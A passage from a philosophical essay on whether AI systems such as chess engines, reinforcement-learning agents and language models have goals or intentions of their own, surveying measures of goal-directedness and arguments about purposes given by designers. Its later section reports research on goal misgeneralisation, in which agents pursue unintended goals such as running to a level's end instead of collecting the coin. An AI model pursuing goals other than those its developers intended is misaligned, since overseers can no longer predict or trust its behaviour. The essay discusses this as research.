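| Frankfurt | No agent distinct from the mechanism | The same | Arguably, when it searches |
| Dung, on goal-directedness | Minimal at most | Minimal at most | High, when it searches |

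Most of these verdicts apply an account to a case the philosopher never discussed, and a defender could resist some of them. The accounts disagree most about the lookup table. It behaves exactly like a program that searches, so any account on which it doesn't pursue an end must depend on something besides the moves it actually makes.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock of just the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

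Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, then

chance of cheese = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter changes q to 0.1 and the mouse has time to learn this. Left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that is after cheese will switch.

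Two further tests show what the mouse's choice is for. The cheese is the mouse's end if the mouse responds to changes in how it can get cheese even when nothing further depends on the cheese, and stops responding when its own moves no longer affect anything. Being on the right-hand square fails the first test, because the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice once its position makes no difference to whether it gets cheese. Being on that square is therefore only a means of getting the cheese.

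The thermostat is not an agent by this definition, and neither is the lookup table. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat to do the opposite, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished network usually does not.

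### Goal-directedness as successful prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They begin with a candidate goal, expressed as a utility U, and predict how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, assuming nothing else about it. For a single decision, the predicted probability of option d is

P(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / [sum of exp(β·U(d′)) over all options d′]

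where U(d) is the expected utility of the option. With β at zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. The measure, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, takes whichever β predicts the system's real behaviour best and compares that prediction with a random guess:

MEG = average of [log P(action taken) − log(1 / number of options)]

For a series of decisions, the terms are added together. For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess between two options, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single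 choice between two options.

MEG measures evidence for a goal. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best policy's score fell, because success at an easier task is more likely to be luck. The score also depends heavily on which variables are chosen. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score when measured on its own actions, because some utility function always rewards exactly what it did. Scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore tell us very little.

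### The intention with which an agent acts

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention with which an agent acts roughly as follows. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason for acting as it does. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

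In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ some alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y held at the values π would have produced

and no smaller set of outcomes, or narrower set of circumstances, would satisfy the inequality. The requirement of minimality keeps out side effects, while the use of a set allows for mixed motives. Someone might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and not give at all if only one of these applied.

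The definition handles Anscombe's man at the pump well. He would still pump for his wages if the household's death were guaranteed, but he would go home if his wages were guaranteed, so he intends to earn the wages and not to kill the household. The definition also explains why a chess engine that sacrifices a knight doesn't intend to lose it, even if it foresees the loss. The engine wouldn't rate a different move more highly just because that move was certain to lose a knight.

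Utilities are hard to observe, so there is also a behavioural version, in which researchers fix the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels with the coin always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to collect the coin. An agent trained with the coin in many places did change course.

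They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat it alone. It recommended the aspirin once the message added that an ambulance was on its way. By the definition, the model had intended its first answer to get an ambulance there.

Another of their trials shows how the behavioural version can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. It is much more likely that the extra sentence made the subject of the text more salient to the model. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and utility-based versions agree for an agent that responds optimally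 to every change and switches policy only when it has something to gain. GPT-4 was not such an agent, so a change in its behaviour could have several explanations.

### Reversing the rules of chess

Suppose that from tomorrow the player who gets checkmated wins. We give a search engine the new scoring for checkmate and leave a trained network as it was. In one position White has these three moves:

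| White's move | What happens | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | White gives checkmate | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Q | The game continues, with White a knight up | +3 | +3 |
| S | Black's only legal reply checkmates White | −1,000 | +1,000 |

When the scoring changes, the engine switches from M to S, which chess problemists would call a selfmate. The network, if it was well trained, will keep playing M and losing under the new scoring until somebody retrains it.

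As with swapping AlphaZero's scores after training, the change has little effect until the search can reach a checkmate. The engine still scores an extra knight at +3, although an extra knight may not help a player who wants to be checkmated. The engine's programmers would have to work out a new evaluation function or have the machine learn one.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the engine adapts within the range of its search, but the network doesn't adapt. The network's training process would adapt if somebody ran it again.

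MEG, however, does not distinguish them. If a position has only two moves, one that gives mate and one that leads to being mated, and a network chooses the first 99 percent of the time, its MEG with respect to winning is 0.64 under the old rules. It is still 0.64 under the new rules, even though the network now loses 99 times in 100, because a negative β predicts consistent losing as well as a positive β predicts consistent winning. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this property and suggest giving a minus sign to any system that does worse than random play. The network then scores −0.64 under the new rules, while the engine, which always makes the right choice, keeps its 0.69.

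None of these definitions settles how to describe the edit to a single number in the engine. We could say that the edit informed the engine of the new rules and that it still plays to win, or that the edit replaced its goal of giving checkmate with the goal of suffering it. Both descriptions fit the engine equally well, but in a person they would be different events. A player who hears about the new rules changes her moves but still wants to win, while a player who takes a bribe to lose still understands the rules but no longer wants to win. Some general game-playing programs read the rules of each new game from a file, including what counts as a win. In these programs the rules and the goal can be changed separately, so there is a better case for saying that such a program pursues winning as such.

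### Measurements in language models

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, observes that a game-playing agent may pursue its goal well but only in a narrow setting, whereas a language model can act in many settings but may change its behaviour because of irrelevant details in the prompt. Poor results are also ambiguous, because a model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be using its abilities.

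Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this formula:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given the model's abilities − random result)

If a model builds towers that average 17 cm, when random choices would average 15 cm and full use of its abilities would average 18 cm, its score is 2/3. A clumsy model can score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

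The tasks involved stacking three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, with a typical error of 10 percent per measurement. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model estimated the height of one block when that was its only task. They then asked it to build the tallest possible two-block tower and simulated how well it would have done if it had estimated heights as accurately as before. In other tasks, the model had to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with distractions and random slips.

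Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

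Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest, but how to interpret the shortfall still matters. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that skipped measurements could have been pursuing a different end rather than none. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the formula measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

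Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model. They had it move through grids toward a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. It took an optimal step 97.3 percent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 percent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

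When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal steps were toward it. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always override this association. This resembles the caution of Leela's policy network.

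They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Only about 70 percent of squares in the reconstructed maps were correct, but the goal was usually within two squares of its true position. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many errors came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but one or two of the four possible steps will be optimal on almost any map, so a fair number of errors would be right on the reconstructed map by chance. Altering the activations at single layers also did not reliably change the model's steps. The evidence that the model acts on its map is therefore weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, where researchers altered a network's plan and it usually took the new route.

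Other proposals have not yet produced measurements. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, suggest scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and averaging the results. They use "intentionality" to mean this profile of behaviour, which is different from aboutness and not quite the same as doing something on purpose. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, already includes their definition, but nobody has yet shown that two raters would give the same system the same score.

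### Whether the end belongs to the system

A description can be useful without being true. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise this objection to measures like MEG. They ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and whether it would still want cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. The behaviour fits many such goals, and a researcher has to choose one before measuring anything. With a second mouse, each mouse's best move may depend on what the other is trying to do, and the calculations soon become intractable. They conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

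Their examples show that we often cannot say exactly which end a system has, but this is also true of people. A man who goes to the kitchen at night may not know whether he wanted cheese in particular, but he was not wandering at random. Experiments can narrow the possibilities, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. Intractable calculations would be an obstacle to measuring a goal even if the goal were real.

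Dung replies, following Dennett, that minimal goal-directedness consists in patterns of behaviour that exist whether or not anyone takes the intentional stance. List's reply concerns levels of description. A person is a mechanism at the level of cells, and we still say that people mean to vote or to turn up for work. Describing an AI system as a mechanism therefore doesn't show that talk of its goals is a convenient fiction.

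These replies establish that the patterns can be real and that a mechanism can have ends, but not that a particular end belongs to a particular mechanism. The lookup table shows why that needs a separate argument. Its pattern of play is as real as any engine's, and it never loses. But if we reversed the rules of noughts and crosses, its entries would stay the same. The person who compiled it would have to start again, and the original entries were good because that person understood the game.

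We therefore need to know what sustains the pattern, and where. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal, or only appears to have a goal. A chess engine that searches for its moves does fairly well by that standard. It stores a score for checkmate, uses it to choose moves, and plays differently when the score changes. The objection has much more force against a network that has finished training, because the training process would have responded to a new rule, but it ended before the first game.

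## Purposes given by a designer and purposes of one's own

People decide what a chess network will learn to do, and they decide when its training stops. It is tempting to conclude that the network's end is really theirs. The argument from conferral, as we can call it, has three steps:

1. A chess engine aims at winning only because somebody made it do so.
2. An end that exists only through somebody else's choice belongs to the chooser.
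3. The end of winning therefore belongs to the engine's makers, and the engine has no end of its own.

Few people would dispute the first step. The soldiers at the bridge are a counterexample to the second step, but not a decisive one, because they had purposes of their own before the order came and a new engine has none. To test the premise that ends belong to whoever chooses them, we need cases in which nobody was there to accept an end.

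### Where the argument comes from

In the *Physics*, Aristotle contrasted plants and animals, which have a source of change within themselves, with beds and cloaks, which get their form from a craftsman. He borrowed Antiphon's example of a buried bed. If the rotting wood sent up a shoot, it would grow into wood, not another bed.

Kant made a similar comparison in 1790 between a watch and a tree. One wheel of a watch can move another but cannot make one, and the watch cannot replace a lost part. A tree grows its own leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so each part is both a means and an end for the rest. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes both philosophers as distinguishing extrinsic from intrinsic purpose. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because its maker or user gives it, while an organism's is intrinsic because its own activity is directed at its growth, survival and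 reproduction. On this distinction, a chess engine's purpose is extrinsic.

John Searle drew a parallel distinction about meaning. The words on an exit sign are about the exit only because people use them that way, so their intentionality is derived, whereas a person's thoughts have original intentionality. Lavazza (2018) explains in *Human Beings and Robots* that Searle also recognised "as-if" intentionality, where something merely seems to have states that are about things, as when we call a lawn thirsty. Deep Blue's record of the position had derived intentionality, because its programmers made it stand for the chessboard, but on Searle's view its desire to win was only as-if, like the lawn's thirst. This conclusion is stronger than the one the argument from conferral aims at, because it implies that the machine contained no end that could belong to either it or its makers.

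The philosopher Don Berkich argues that action raises a separate difficulty, the problem of original agency. On this view, a robot inherits all of its agency from its designer, and intelligence requires original agency at least as much as original intentionality. We can imagine a machine that has original intentionality but lacks original agency. Its states would mean something whether or not anyone interpreted them, but everything it did would still carry out somebody else's plan. Showing that a machine's states have their own meaning would therefore not be enough to show that its ends are its own.

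### Serving a purpose and having one

Suppose a father programs an engine to play as hard as it can against his daughter, but hopes that she will beat it. The engine's moves are directed at winning. If ends belonged to whoever chose them, winning would be the father's end, but he wants the engine to lose. He does want it to try to win, but that is a wish about what the engine aims at, so it can come true only if the engine aims at something. Someone could reply that "try" is shorthand here for making certain moves, but that assumes what the argument from conferral was supposed to prove.

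In the 1950s, the philosopher Hans Jonas complained that feedback theorists had confused serving a purpose with having one. He thought machines only serve purposes. His distinction also helps against the argument from conferral, because the purpose a machine serves often differs from the result its behaviour is directed at. Deep Blue's behaviour was directed at winning chess games, but the purpose it served was publicity for IBM, and a narrow loss would probably have served that purpose quite well.

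Some dogs are born with an end that people gave them through breeding. Shepherds have spent centuries breeding collies that are keen to gather other animals together. A collie that rounds up the children at a birthday party is pursuing an end that exists because of those shepherds' choices, though none of them wanted the children rounded up. Hardly anyone would say that the urge to herd belongs to the breeders and not to the dog. The dog also had no earlier purposes that allowed it to accept or refuse this one.

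A defender of the argument can point out that a collie, unlike an engine, is alive, gets hungry and feels things. But then, as with the soldiers, the argument depends on what the engine lacks, not on where its purpose came from.

### Dennett's vending machine and survival robot

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) accepts that machines get their purposes from people, but replies that humans also got theirs from outside themselves.

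Dennett begins with a device that tests coins in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the device into a certain state, and it accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state. We call this a mistake only because of what the builders and owners want the device to do. In Panama, the same device could not distinguish American quarters from the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, which were struck from the same stock. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it to detect quarter-balboas, accepting one would be correct from the first coin on and accepting an American quarter would be a mistake, although nothing inside the device had changed. If it arrived in Panama by accident, its state would mean nothing there until somebody put it to use.

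The philosopher Jerry Fodor dismissed vending machines as irrelevant, on the grounds that such artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett tests how far this reasoning extends with a thought experiment in which you want to see the year 2401 and can survive only by hibernating in a capsule. A fixed installation might end up in the path of a new freeway, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot. For four centuries the robot must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other people's robots for scarce supplies. Since you will be unconscious, you have to build it to make its own plans, monitor its own states and set itself subsidiary goals. Some of these goals could take a century, and some could be bad for you. Another robot might even persuade it to stop looking after you.

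Anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot merely seems to plan and decide. Dennett then points out that the story is a version of the biologist Richard Dawkins's account of living bodies as survival machines for their genes. We exist because we helped genes to persist, just as the robot exists to protect its sleeper. Like the robot, we have also taken up ends that don't serve that original purpose, so if its purposes are only derived, ours are too.

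One argument is that natural selection has no foresight or purposes, so it could not have given us any, and our ends must have begun with us. Dennett agrees that nothing in the process represents anything, but he argues that it is still sensitive to reasons. Hearts spread because they pumped blood well, not because of the rhythm they made, even though nobody ever considered that reason.

The argument from conferral applies only to ends that somebody chose, so the answer does exempt human ends from it. But it makes owning an end depend entirely on nobody having chosen it. If we discovered that a laboratory had designed the first human beings, the answer would imply that everything people have ever wanted belonged to the laboratory. It also implies that an engine that got its aim from a mindless process would own that aim, however simple the engine was.

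Searle instead holds that a mental state gets its meaning from what the brain is like now, not from where the brain came from. This blocks Dennett's comparison, but it also gives up the premise that ends belong to whoever chooses them. On Searle's view, a machine built to be exactly like a brain, with all its causal powers, would have original intentionality even though it had makers.

Nahas objects that Dennett explains purpose in the wrong order. An artefact has a function only because it contributes to some agent's goal, so we need to understand agents before we can understand artefacts, and we cannot explain what it is for people to have purposes by describing them as artefacts. This is a serious objection to Dennett's theory of purpose, but a weaker one to his use of the robot, since someone who builds an artefact might also be building an agent.

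### Dretske on learned control

Fred Dretske thought that a purpose could become a creature's own through learning. Butlin (2022) sets out Dretske's conditions in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. An internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of its surroundings, and the system must learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird pecks at red pellets while exploring and finds that they are good to eat. It then learns to peck whenever its visual system is in the state correlated with red pellets. That state now controls the pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske was prepared to call it a belief.

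A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but an engineer connected that state to the switch. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer, must have an internal state that correlates with the season, which evolution connected to the colour change. On Dretske's theory, neither the thermostat nor the plant acts. When Dennett asked him about the survival robot, Dretske replied that it could not have original intentionality when new but could acquire it through its experience in service.

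Deep Blue fails Dretske's test, at least for its hand-written parts, because its programmers' understanding of chess explains why its states lead to the moves they do. The case that AlphaZero's network passes is much stronger. If a pattern of activation tends to occur when a king is exposed and makes an attack more likely, the pattern acquired this role because attacking exposed kings led to wins. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks five years earlier.

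Fodor objected that the theory needs a sharp line between the period when a state acquires its meaning and the later period when it can be mistaken, and he questioned whether anything marks that line. Animals have no such line, but AlphaZero more or less had one at the point when DeepMind stopped training it.

Dennett adds that if trial and error can give a state its function within one lifetime, it can also do so over the history of a species. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, though it has had no chance to learn why this is worth doing. Dretske holds that beliefs and desires cannot explain what the chick does, but Dennett thinks there is a reason for the behaviour and asks how far that reason is the chick's own. He thinks this is a matter of degree, with the cuckoo at one end and a murderer who knows exactly what he is doing at the other.

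Applying Dretske's theory to ends raises a further difficulty. AlphaZero learned almost everything about how to win, but it did not learn that winning was worth +1, because DeepMind had written that into the program. Learning therefore explains how the means became AlphaZero's own, but not how the end could. The same is true of the bird, which learned to eat red pellets but did not learn to find food rewarding. If the bird nevertheless pursues food as its own end, then AlphaZero could also pursue winning as its own end, even though something else set its reward.

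### Butlin on functions and goals

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it classified a picture, received the correct label, and its weights were adjusted to make the right answer more likely. Activations that correlated with pandas came to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to have goals. A heart can also work well or badly, and we don't say that it has goals.

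What AlexNet lacks, on Butlin's account, is any way for its answers to affect what happens next. Whatever it says about one picture, the next picture will be the same. In reinforcement learning each output helps to determine the next input, so a system can benefit from an action that earns nothing now but makes a later reward possible. Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, the method that DeepMind used in a program that learned to play Atari video games. The program estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a). After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

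R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose that picking up a key earns no points and the program currently values it at 0, but it values opening the door with the key at 50. If γ is 0.9, the error is

0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45

and the program raises its estimate for picking up the key. When it next reaches the step before the key, that step will gain value in turn. Over many games, credit for the reward passes back along the whole sequence of actions that leads to it.

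Butlin proposes that a system has goals if it came to produce its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to the consequences of those outputs. Butlin denies that a system is an agent if it only plans using a complete model of its surroundings that a programmer supplied, because its behavior then depends too much on the programmer's knowledge.

He does not discuss chess engines, but the proposal has fairly clear implications for most of them. Deep Blue was largely a planner of this kind, so it had no goal. AlphaZero also started with the rules, but it did have a goal, because it learned from the results of its own games which positions were worth reaching. It kept the goal after training ended, since Butlin thinks an output counts as an action because of the process that led the system to produce it. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's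 estimates had no goal, however well it played, because its predictions in training did not affect which position it saw next.

The chess engine Stockfish is hard to classify. Its volunteers test a proposed change by making the new version play thousands of games against the current one, and adopt the change only if the results are good enough. Wins and losses have therefore shaped the engine for years, including the parts people wrote by hand. But the engine did not do the learning; if anything learned by trial and error to win at chess, it was the whole project, including the volunteers.

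The proposal has the strange consequence that if two networks had exactly the same weights, but one got them through self-play and the other by imitation, they would make the same move in every position, yet only the first would be playing to win. Butlin accepts a similar verdict about people. If a perfect replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp, it would not immediately be an agent. He accepts this because theories based only on what happens at the moment of action have trouble separating AlexNet from the Atari program. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, and the difference between them is why they came to produce the outputs they do.

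On Butlin's account, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word of existing text has no goals, because its predictions never changed the text that came next. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning in which a model works through a task over many steps and receives a reward at the end. This sort of training can produce goals, on the same account.

If Butlin is right, the argument from conferral fails for AlphaZero, which came to have the goal even though engineers chose the reward. On this view, the argument's conclusion is true of Deep Blue, but for a different reason. Deep Blue has no goal because it learned too little, and it would have had none even if its program had come together by accident.

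### Millikan on derived functions

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) shows that a purpose can be derived and still belong to the thing that has it. Millikan begins with proper functions, which depend on history. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped produce more hearts.

Some things with functions have no such history. A chameleon on an unusual surface may turn a colour that no chameleon has been before. The colour still has the function of hiding this chameleon in this place, and it gets that function from the mechanism that produced it. Millikan calls this a derived proper function. A woman's intention to learn the cello similarly gets its function from the capacities that people use to form intentions. Natural selection favoured those capacities, though it never favoured cello playing. On this theory,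 many human purposes are derived, including some that are as much a person's own as any could be.

Artefacts get derived functions from their makers' intentions. A hand-coded engine gets the function of winning from its programmers' intentions, which themselves have derived functions. An engine trained by self-play also gets a function from its makers' intentions, and arguably gets another from its training, which kept the settings that helped it win. The two functions will normally agree, but training could also preserve something the makers never intended, and then they would conflict.

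Millikan's theory weakens the argument from conferral by removing the assumption that a purpose that comes from outside a thing must belong to something outside it. The theory does not establish that an engine pursues an end, since a thing can have a function without pursuing anything, as the chameleon's colour shows.

### Systems that keep themselves going

According to what Nahas calls the autonomy theory, which descends from Kant's account of the tree, only systems that maintain themselves have purposes of their own. A bacterium swims toward sugar and uses it to rebuild the parts it swims with. If it fails to reach sugar for long enough, it dies. Its activity can therefore go well or badly for the bacterium itself, without anyone outside setting the standard.

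On this view, Deep Blue and AlphaZero are equally without purposes. If AlphaZero loses a game, it starts the next one. A loss in training leads to changes in its network, but people supply its electricity and hardware whatever the result. Its continued existence depends on winning only in that its owners might lose interest if it lost.

The condition is hard to state precisely. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, but it has no purposes. Defenders usually respond by also requiring that the system's parts produce and maintain one another. A harder problem is that people pursue ends that have nothing to do with staying alive, and a hunger striker may die for hers. It is plausible that only a living being can sacrifice its life, but it does not follow that only living beings can have ends. Nahas instead describes an agent as pursuing a way of life, made up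 of many goal-directed activities that fit together over its life cycle.

The autonomy theory also gives little support to the argument from conferral. Dennett's robot finds its own energy, and we could imagine it also making its own spare parts. According to the theory, if the robot maintained itself as thoroughly as a bacterium does, it would have purposes of its own, even though somebody built it for a purpose chosen in advance.

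### Popa on human goals

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa reaches nearly the same conclusion as the argument from conferral but grants that some AI systems are agents. Popa uses a definition of agency from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde that is meant to be minimal: an agent is distinct from its surroundings, acts in them by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. Popa thinks an AI system can meet this definition, although the goal it follows belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved it.

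Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. We can explain this only if we know that the designers wanted people to seek help. A system like this can set its own sub-goals, but only to serve goals that people gave it. Popa argues that an animal's goals of survival and reproduction are different because they come from the animal's biology, even if the animal cannot represent them.

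The example shows that we often need to mention human goals to explain what an AI system does. This supports the first step of the argument from conferral, which hardly anyone disputed, but it does not show that the goals are only human. We also need to mention shepherds to explain why collies herd, and it does not follow that herding is only the shepherds' goal.

Popa applies the same reasoning to artificial life. If scientists made organisms that could reproduce, perhaps because this was cheaper than making each generation from scratch, the goals of the research would explain the organisms' offspring and behaviour. Suppose a laboratory assembles a bacterium molecule for molecule identical to one in a nearby pond. On the autonomy theory, both have purposes of their own. On Popa's view, the laboratory bacterium is pursuing the scientists' goals, and presumably so are its descendants a million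 years later, when they no longer have any connection with the project. It is hard to see what would make this true. Popa's underlying concern is that people should remain responsible for the machines they build, but they could be responsible for a machine even if its ends were also its own.

### Whether AlphaZero could acquire new desires

A system that began with an end given by its designer might develop others. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that this development has limits. They dispute the idea that a very capable but narrow system, such as AlphaZero, might suddenly become a general agent, one that can act in many different contexts.

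Jebari and Lundborg distinguish beliefs from desires. A system can acquire new beliefs by learning, but new desires have to come from desires it already has or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. To act in many contexts, a system needs what they call productive desires, which it cannot derive from unproductive ones. A thermostat, for example, has only a desire to switch something on at a certain reading, not a desire about how warm the room is, and nothing more general follows from that. They conclude that AlphaZero could not turn itself into a general agent by self-improvement, though people could build one.

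A critic soon replied that Jebari and Lundborg's argument confuses two ways of acquiring a desire. You can work out that something would be a means to what you already want, or something can modify you. A network has no desires before training, so if new desires could only come from old ones, it could never have a first. Jebari and Lundborg can say that training counts as an outside influence, but that depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The program that adjusts the network's weights is outside the agent if the agent is only the network, but if the agent includes that program, the new desires came from within.

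Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion about AlphaZero seems right, but for a simpler reason. AlphaZero can only choose moves, and its only feedback is the result of a game, so more training would just make it better at board games. The argument does not apply to systems that train on many kinds of task. It also does not help to show that an engine's desires are not its own. They list natural selection among the outside influences, so human desires began from outside as well.

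### Ends that nobody chose

The argument from conferral assumes that a system pursues the goal its makers gave it. With trained systems, we have to check this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded the CoinRun agent only for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent seeking the end of the level would have received as much reward as one seeking coins. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level.

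When the coin moved, the agent still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in even a few percent of the training levels made the problem much less common. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent collected far more keys than it could use.

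Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found further examples later in 2022. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing points. As in CoinRun, the designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the agent had learned to pursue a different goal. It followed its partner, which had earned the same reward during training.

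No designer chose reaching the end of the level as the CoinRun agent's goal, so if the argument from conferral is right, that goal belongs to nobody. Popa discusses a Mars rover that learns to explore and falls into a hole, and treats this as a failure to achieve its goal of exploring, which better design should prevent. That is good advice for the engineers in both cases. But the rover's behaviour was not directed at the hole, whereas the CoinRun agent got past one obstacle after another to reach the wall at the end of the level. To predict what the agent would do on a new level, we would need to know the goal it was actually pursuing, because its designers' goal would mislead us.

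The experiment is also a problem for historical accounts of goals. Butlin explains a system's goal by the reward that shaped its behaviour, and in CoinRun that reward came from the coin. The agent may therefore have been pursuing the coin and run past it by mistake, as a frog snaps at a lead pellet when its eye has signalled a fly. Or it may have been pursuing the end of the level and succeeded. Both descriptions fit the training equally well. Dennett holds that when more than one account of a thing's function has good support, no further fact settles which is correct, and he says the same about people.

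Looking inside a network can sometimes narrow the possible explanations of its behavior. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in or near the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent went to it in some mazes and toward the corner in others. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activations in these channels without changing the maze, they could often send the agent to a place they chose. This is good evidence that the agent represented the cheese's position and used it to decide where to go, and it is the kind of experiment that is missing for the Sokoban network's targets.

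The designers wanted the agent to find cheese, but it also learned to head for the corner, which nobody intended. If ends belonged to whoever chose them, finding the cheese would be the designers' end, and reaching the corner would be the agent's own or nobody's. Yet the agent acquired both tendencies from the same training, with the same reward.

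## Whether intending requires thinking of oneself as the agent

The maze-solving agent's habit of heading for the corner may belong to nobody else, but it does not follow that the agent intends to go there. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued that no machine intends anything, because an intention is partly a thought about oneself as oneself, and machines cannot have such thoughts. Her argument runs:

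1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to form intentions.
2. Only a thing with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
3. No machine has such a perspective.
4. Machines are therefore not agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but philosophers have found reasons to doubt each of them.

### Baker's argument

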